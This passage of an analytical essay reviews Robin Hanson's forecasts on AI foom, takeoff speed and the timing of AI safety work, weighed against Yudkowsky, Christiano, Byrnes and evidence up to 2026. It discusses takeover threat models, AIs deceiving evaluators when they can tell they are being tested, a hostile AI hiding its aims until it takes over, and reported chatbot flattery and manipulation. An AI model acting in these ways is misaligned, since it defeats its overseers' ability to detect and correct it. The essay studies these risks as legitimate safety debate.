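The success of general models counts more against Hanson's view. In an earlier post, *An Outside View of AI Control*, he expected the vast majority of advanced software to do narrow tasks. Instead, the leading products are single models that do a very wide range of work. Yudkowsky later claimed that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found no clear statement in the debate that Yudkowsky himself expected simple designs to generalise so widely, so Hanson's miss was not a clear forecasting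 success for Yudkowsky.

The same post defends Hanson by citing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. But the transformer's central idea is simple, and much of the difference between the two models came from extra computing power and the engineering needed to use it.

The engineering record supports Hanson's claim about how innovation happens but leaves open his claim about the nature of intelligence. A hundred engineering improvements don't show that intelligence has a hundred parts, because some improvements, such as a technique that stops a training run from crashing, aren't mental tools. A trained network could still contain thousands of specialised tools that nobody designed.

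### Whether one project could pull far ahead

In 2008, AI researchers were using many incompatible designs. Yudkowsky thought AIs would have difficulty sharing what they had learned, and that even two systems with the same design would have thoughts "effectively written in a different language". He expected improvements to stay mostly inside the system that made them, which would help one project get far ahead of the rest. Hanson replied that new technologies often start out in a confusing variety of forms and then converge on a standard.

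Hanson was right. Transformers now handle text, images and speech, and developers routinely reuse parts of one model in another. They can sometimes average the parameters of two related image generators and get a working model. The transformer is the best example of a large innovation that didn't give its inventors a lasting lead. Google researchers published it, and OpenAI built GPT on it. The transformer's advantage was modest at small scale, so a small team would have struggled to exploit it alone.

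Yudkowsky also guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. If so, a small group could have overtaken the world from a basement. But the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and leading developers now need huge data centres. Hanson had emphasized hardware much more. Yudkowsky's emphasis on algorithms has held up better recently, since Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training computation.

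*Foom Update* pointed out that the best systems were not much better than the second- and third-best. That was still true of public models in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close together, and the best downloadable models were some months behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index, although Fable scored 17 points higher when Epoch graded real work by hand.

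Public models are an imperfect guide, however. The Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Two rivals with powerful secret models don't match the lone runaway project that Yudkowsky described, but outsiders can't tell how far apart those models are.

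A lead of a few months could also become much more important. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would be equal to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Hanson's claim that nobody will pull far ahead therefore depends partly on how fast AI can improve itself.

### Whether AI is improving itself explosively

In 2022, Hanson wrote in *Foom Update* that the impressive new systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". This is no longer a good argument against foom, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Recursive self-improvement has begun in a broad sense, but people disagree about how much it speeds up progress.

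In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed the unusual strength of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. A month later, one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

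The strongest sign of acceleration is the record of pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

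DeepMind's steady index and OpenAI's acceleration may both be real, since they concern different companies and measures. Kavukcuoglu gave a judgement about causes but no measurement of a speed-up. METR's calculation shows that something changed at OpenAI, but not that AI researchers caused it, and a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that useful abilities grow seven times faster. This isn't foom, because the improvement has taken months and several companies remain close together. But it is a problem for forecasts, like Hanson's, that rely on past rates of progress.

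Whether the feedback could become explosive depends on how much software progress extra research effort produces. In the usual model, Epoch AI explains, the threshold is a return of 1, meaning that doubling the total research effort to date doubles the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research and the return is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last and progress accelerates. If the return is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress slows. Published estimates are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

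The transformer results make an explosion look less likely in one respect. If the biggest gains appear only in large training runs, automated researchers can't obtain them just by thinking faster. They also need more chips. Patel and Han's findings may make an explosion look more likely. They credit Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could speed up much of the work on data simply by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. In September 2026, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* concluded that data shortages would slow an explosion but probably not stop it.

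### A transition lasting about a decade

Hanson's most complete statement after ChatGPT appeared was *AI Risk, Again*, published on Overcoming Bias in March 2023. He predicted that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy would probably enter a roughly decade-long transition, most likely because of AI. Afterwards the economy would double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. Growth might speed up again within another year or two.

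Hanson forecast extraordinary growth, with the economy doubling every three months and so growing sixteenfold in a year. He based this on the human, farming and industrial revolutions, in which, he argued, large parts of the existing world had taken off together. He objected to the idea that one tiny part could suddenly overwhelm everything else.

Hanson also said that foom would require one project to find an extremely powerful innovation and keep it from rivals. Its system would have to surpass others in nearly every important area, coordinate its enormous operations and pursue its own goals. For this to end in disaster, those goals would also have to go badly wrong without the owners noticing in time. Hanson thought it was a mistake to consider this combination likely. Without foom, he expected AI ventures to be like today's companies, which sometimes escape their owners' control but are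 each too small to endanger everyone.

The main reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, rejected Hanson's reliance on historical trends. It argued that to judge whether a huge nuclear bomb could kill everyone, people should work out what the bomb would do, not consult a table of past economic growth. It also said that a superintelligent AI could easily coordinate itself and build its own economy, so the obstacles Hanson described would hardly slow it down.

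Someone who was evidently Hanson answered in the comments that this assumed the conclusion. The AI becomes superintelligent only after foom, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. That is a strong answer to the claim that superintelligence removes every obstacle. Another commenter replied that the owners might miss it anyway, because developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic way to stop training when a model acquired them. Hanson's side responded that companies watch their revenue closely and would investigate if customers left. The commenter pointed out that a hostile AI might not reduce revenue before it tried to take over.

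Hanson's historical argument also relies on three past transitions, which are too few to show that the next one will last about ten years. They don't clearly show that change starts everywhere at once either, since the industrial revolution began in Britain and gave it great power over other countries. The history does support his narrower point that no small group has ever grown from almost nothing to outweigh the whole world economy within weeks.

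*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described Christiano as taking over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson. Christiano's 2026 forecast of very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within a year shows that gradualism implies little about when advanced AI will arrive or how safe it will be. Hanson's account of a shared boom would still hold if AI transformed the economy in the 2030s and many firms took part, even though the boom would come more than a century before his median date for human-level AI.

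## The claim that it was too early to work on AI risk

If human-level AI is a century away and will arrive gradually, most work on its dangers can wait. But Hanson also needed reasons to think early work would be worth little, and a way to tell when to stop waiting.

### The case for waiting

Hanson's simplest argument is about money. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, an Overcoming Bias post from June 2022, he wrote that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a dollar saved in 2019 grows to $1.41 by 2026 and to nearly $600 by 2150, the median date he later gave for human-level AI. The argument for saving is therefore strong on Hanson's timeline but weak for anyone who expected to need the research within a decade.

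He also told AI Impacts that useful safety work needs a concrete design. Engineers planning a nuclear plant ask what would happen if a pipe burst or a strut broke, and then if any two parts failed together. They can study these failures, most of which never occur, because they have a specific plan. Hanson thought people almost never did this well with "really abstract sparse descriptions of systems".

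Hanson expected most AI problems to resemble car crashes, which are small and local, so people can learn from the early ones. He granted some exceptions, such as weapons that two rival countries would both be better off never building. But he doubted that AI would bring many problems of this kind, or that anyone could do much about them far in advance.

When Bergal raised the case for field building, Hanson asked her to imagine getting people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He said the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time until people need it, and that being off by a factor of ten or a thousand would be "crazy".

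The comparison assumes that AI was far away, which is the point in dispute. Nobody in the year 1000 knew that atoms existed, whereas researchers in 2019 already had neural networks, and some thought these might lead to human-level AI. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before the first atomic bombs. Someone who began studying nuclear war that year would have been early, but not absurdly so. Hanson thought AI researchers in 2019 were more like people in the year 1000 than people in 1933, but his only support for this was his timeline.

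### How many people, and how much attention

Hanson thought a dozen people might be enough to think about future AI problems in the abstract. He could justify about 100 if their work also advanced other subjects, and he gave AI risk researchers some credit for pushing decision theory in new directions. He did not count people fixing faults in existing systems, where he expected nearly all the effort to go eventually.

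The field soon outgrew the limits Hanson suggested. In LessWrong posts, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, including roughly 600 technical researchers. Many of these people study current models, though, so fewer do the kind of work Hanson wanted to limit.

He was more bothered by how much attention AI risk got from people who think seriously about the future. He guessed that tens or hundreds of thousands of people did this on the side, and that far too many of them focused on AI risk, which they could do little about. He wanted them to explore many scenarios, roughly in proportion to their probability, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. For example, he suggested a book of twenty chapters with one on AI risk.

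In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (November 2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked what the other nineteen chapters would be about. He thought that either technological development would stop for good or advanced AI would become central to everything that followed. Byrnes has a point, because scenarios overlap. A chapter on colonising space, for example, would still have to cover AI's role. But this overlap shows only that AI is important. People can study its effects on the future without concentrating on how it might kill everyone.

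Hanson disagreed less with people doing technical work than his tone suggests. Bergal described Christiano's plan for making systems like those of 2019 safe, in which a combination of AIs checks a slightly smarter AI, and the process then repeats. Hanson said he had no objection at all to this work if existing techniques might produce broad human-level AI within twenty years, but he thought that unlikely.

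### Whether 2019 was too early to build a field

By 2019, it was late to start working on making language models behave. OpenAI released ChatGPT a little over three years after the interview. An American doctorate usually takes five or six years, so a student who began one in the autumn of 2019 would have finished in 2024 or 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots.

However, ChatGPT was not human-level AI. If that arrives in 2150, a field begun in 2019 started 131 years early, more than twenty times the length of a doctorate. Hanson also had no objection to work on problems that had already appeared, so he could say that chatbots became a problem in 2022 and that people should have been trained then. Experienced machine-learning researchers can change subject in months. This defence is reasonable, but newcomers learn faster when someone already knows which problems are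 worth their time, and most of the people who knew this in 2022 had started before the need was obvious.

Byrnes raised a harder problem for the rule, which is that the right time to start depends on how long the safety work takes as well as on when AI arrives. If advanced AI will arrive in 2045 and learning to control it takes thirty years, researchers needed to start in 2015, however smoothly AI develops. Hanson had a method for estimating the time until AI, but no estimate of how long the safety work would take.

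Byrnes also thought the chance to make some important choices was already passing. Today's research influences what kind of AI people end up building, and a dangerous approach is easier to give up decades before it works than after somebody has put working code online. This is a good reason in principle to start early, but developers went ahead with large language models anyway, and it is hard to name an approach that the industry abandoned because of early safety arguments.

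### What became of the early research

The most successful early alignment research is probably *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. They wanted to teach a program a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. A person watched two short clips of the program's behaviour and picked the better one. A separate neural network learned to predict these choices, and the program trained to do what the network predicted the person would prefer. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot could do a backflip.

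OpenAI later applied this approach to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with much the same method, and learning from human preferences became a standard way to train chatbots.

Christiano and his colleagues had a distant problem in mind and found a partial solution before most companies needed one, which is evidence against waiting. But they worked on systems that they could run and watch fail, as Hanson recommended. He seems to have been right that researchers need something concrete to work on, but wrong that they had to wait for anything like the final system, since a simulated robot was enough.

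It is harder to say how much the early start helped. Companies selling chatbots would surely have looked for a way to make them follow instructions, and might have found this one within a year or two. The method also made chatbots more useful and so easier to sell, which probably sped up the development that worried safety researchers.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, has a more mixed record. Early researchers found neurons in image-recognition networks that responded to curves or to dogs' heads. Later researchers applied the same general approach to language models but had to rework the methods. Basic questions were still open in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that, contrary to the standard view, most individual neurons are understandable.

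The abstract theory of agents has had the least visible use. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied questions such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Its work in logic and decision theory was original, but developers have made little use of it in training today's models. In 2024 the institute announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research.

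In these three cases, people later made more use of the work that was closer to a running system. That fits Hanson's view of how safety research succeeds, but three cases picked with hindsight are weak evidence, and the theory could still prove useful for later systems.

### Whether problems show small signs first

Small failures are now easy to find. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. Much as Hanson expected, these failures were small compared with the disasters people feared, the public could see them, and the companies responded quickly.

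People can see a failure without knowing how to fix it, though. Byrnes had imagined a decade or two of steadily worsening accidents. In his scenario, every proposed fix either failed or made the AI less useful, so people kept experimenting with the more powerful designs.

Microsoft first responded to Bing's strange replies by limiting the length of conversations, because long ones seemed to confuse the model. The limit could make such replies rarer without correcting their cause in the model. Developers who fix faults as they appear may likewise remove the warning signs of a problem but not its cause.

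Developers may still find better fixes by experimenting on real models, which is how Hanson said people would make progress. But if the obvious fix only hides the problem, they need time to discover that and try another, so a short warning period might not be enough.

Some signs may also be hard to see. In his 2023 Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson granted that AIs might deceive people when they could get away with it. He said humans do this too, which is why people test for deception in unusual situations and watch more closely when circumstances change fast. Such tests help less if an AI can tell when it is being tested.

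### Whether early alarms discredited later ones

Hanson worried that people who warned about AI too soon would make everyone stop listening. He compared them to space enthusiasts, who had said for fifty years that it was time to colonise space. He said an engineer who warns that a pipe could break keeps her credibility if it holds, but loses it if she said it would break soon. He thought 100 careful experts could warn of a risk without losing credibility, as computer security experts do, but not if 100,000 fans were shouting alongside them.

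Byrnes answered that nearly everything he read on AI safety was careful to say that nobody knew when advanced AI would come. He also called it an open secret that many people working full-time in the field thought advanced AI was fairly likely within ten or twenty years. Hanson could reply that outsiders respond to the alarm they hear, regardless of the experts' caveats.

By 2026 the warnings had not made people stop listening. An AP-NORC poll published that October was headlined *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI by early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law.

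The early campaigners can't take all the credit, since people had also seen what the products could do and had begun to worry about their jobs. Hanson's worry could still prove right. He expected the damage to come when a boom faded without disaster and the public concluded that computer people exaggerate, and the current boom has not faded yet.

### The dispute over agency failure

In March 2019 Christiano published *What Failure Looks Like*, an essay about how people might gradually lose influence over the future without a sudden takeover. Hanson replied the next month in the post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He read Christiano as describing an agency problem, which arises when someone acts on another person's behalf and that person can't fully check the work. Shareholders have this problem with managers. Hanson objected that no result in the economic literature shows that the problem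 gets worse when the agent is smarter.

According to Hanson, Christiano answered that he was worried about wealth shifting away from humans and had not meant an agency problem. Hanson told AI Impacts that this baffled him. Any large social change can redistribute wealth, he said, and he did not see why AI would do so more suddenly or require earlier work. He also pointed out that a reason to expect a bad outcome isn't by itself a reason to start work early.

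He returned to agency in the Quillette essay, where he accepted that AIs might collect agency rents, the extra gains managers can take when distant owners can't see what is going on. An AI doing work its owners can't easily follow might be freer to use its powers for its own benefit. He still found no evidence that such rents grow with the gap in intelligence.

This attributes the danger to work that is hard to check, which is probably right. But smarter agents tend to get work that is harder to check, so the risk from such work is difficult to separate from the risk from smarter agents. The literature Hanson relied on concerns human agents, whose overseers are about as clever as they are. His answer to this problem was that people would have their own AI advisers. That depends on the advisers being more trustworthy than the AIs they check.

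### What Hanson has said about risk since 2019

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* Hanson thought it most likely that many competing firms would supply AIs of similar ability, and that customers would drop any that served them badly. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the company would notice quickly and replace it. An AI in charge of an army could do more damage before anyone cut off its supplies, but Hanson compared this to a military coup, a danger that societies already know how to manage. He thought the owner of an AI that might hurt bystanders should carry liability insurance. He was puzzled that so many people rejected foom and still thought AI risk urgent.

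One reader of a forum linkpost to the essay complained that Hanson gave his own argument for safety without engaging with the arguments for risk. For example, the coup comparison leaves out that a general needs thousands of soldiers to go along with him, and some may refuse. That safeguard would be weaker if AIs did the soldiers' work too. Insurance has a similar gap, since no insurer could pay out after a catastrophe that killed its customers.

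In early 2023, Hanson gave a probability of less than 1% that a fast AI takeoff ends the world, according to Hanania in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. This estimate leaves out slower ways for things to go wrong. It is consistent with his 2019 remark that a half-percent chance of arrival next year would be high enough to act on, because 1% spread over a century is only about 0.01% a year.

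The estimate is low because he multiplied the chances of three rare things: a very large advance, a technology that improves abilities across the board, and a powerful invention that one project keeps secret for long. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. But a very large advance in AI might well be a broad one, and its owner would have good reason to hide it. If the first still had a one-in-ten chance, but the second had a one-in-two chance given the first, and the third had a one-in-two chance given both, the chance of all three would be one in forty.

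In the Quillette essay, Hanson ranked AI fears from reasonable to overwrought. He took seriously the possibility that AI would suddenly take most jobs and leave people without AI-related assets to starve, and he again recommended insurance against it. He was less worried that AIs would have bad values. He argued that firms and their customers roughly choose how AIs behave, and that they test for misbehaviour because they bear most of the losses from mistakes. A commenter on a LessWrong linkpost compared GPT-4 with reports of the raw model before it learned from human feedback. The comparison supports Hanson's argument, but it also weakens his earlier claim that it was too early to work on AI risk, because the training that let firms choose their models' behaviour came out of early alignment research.

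Hanson also accused people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it as an outsider group that deserves suspicion. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, another 2023 post, he reported that most people who answered him worried far more about different values in AIs than in human descendants, but could hardly explain why. He thought cultural change would make human values very different from today's in any case.

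The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, accepted that trying to control the values of future beings should make people uncomfortable. But he thought Hanson inferred too quickly that AIs that fit into the human economy would have values like ours. Hanson had argued that law mostly keeps people from robbing and killing each other, and that anyone who starts a violent seizure of property has to fear being the next victim. Carlsmith doubted that the law would still protect humans once AIs held most of the hard power. He also replied to the point about drifting values that if future humans would come to want things we consider worthless, that is a reason to worry about them too, rather than to stop worrying about AI.

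By 2026 Hanson was saying outright that AIs are humanity's descendants. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, an interview from that year, he said that evolution has made people suspicious of rivals who live alongside them, even close relatives, but indulgent towards descendants who are quite different. He argued that AIs count as descendants rather than rivals because people will make them and pass on their own features to them. He meant this literally, in the Darwinian sense that a descendant is anything that has some of your features because you had them, whether through DNA, imitation or some new way.

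Even if AIs are descendants in that sense, people needn't welcome whatever they do, just as parents can love a child and still object to being murdered by it. Hanson proposed that AIs share human law, finance and government, so that any AI tempted to take everything from humans would have reason to fear that the same could then happen to AIs.

He also told Info-Tech Research Group that the current boom was probably not the last one and that it was too early to regulate AI. He said that regulation has gone best when it dealt with specific things that had gone wrong repeatedly, and that not much was going wrong with AI. By then bereaved families had sued OpenAI and Character.AI over suicides that followed long exchanges with chatbots, so that last claim is open to dispute.

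His biggest fear by then was a world government that would enforce rules against further growth. He said it would be "pretty bad" if AI killed off humans, but he mainly wants civilisation to grow and to be full of creatures who find their lives meaningful. He doesn't much mind if their values differ from his. Starting alignment work too late is therefore less bad by his values than by those of someone who wants humans to stay in charge.
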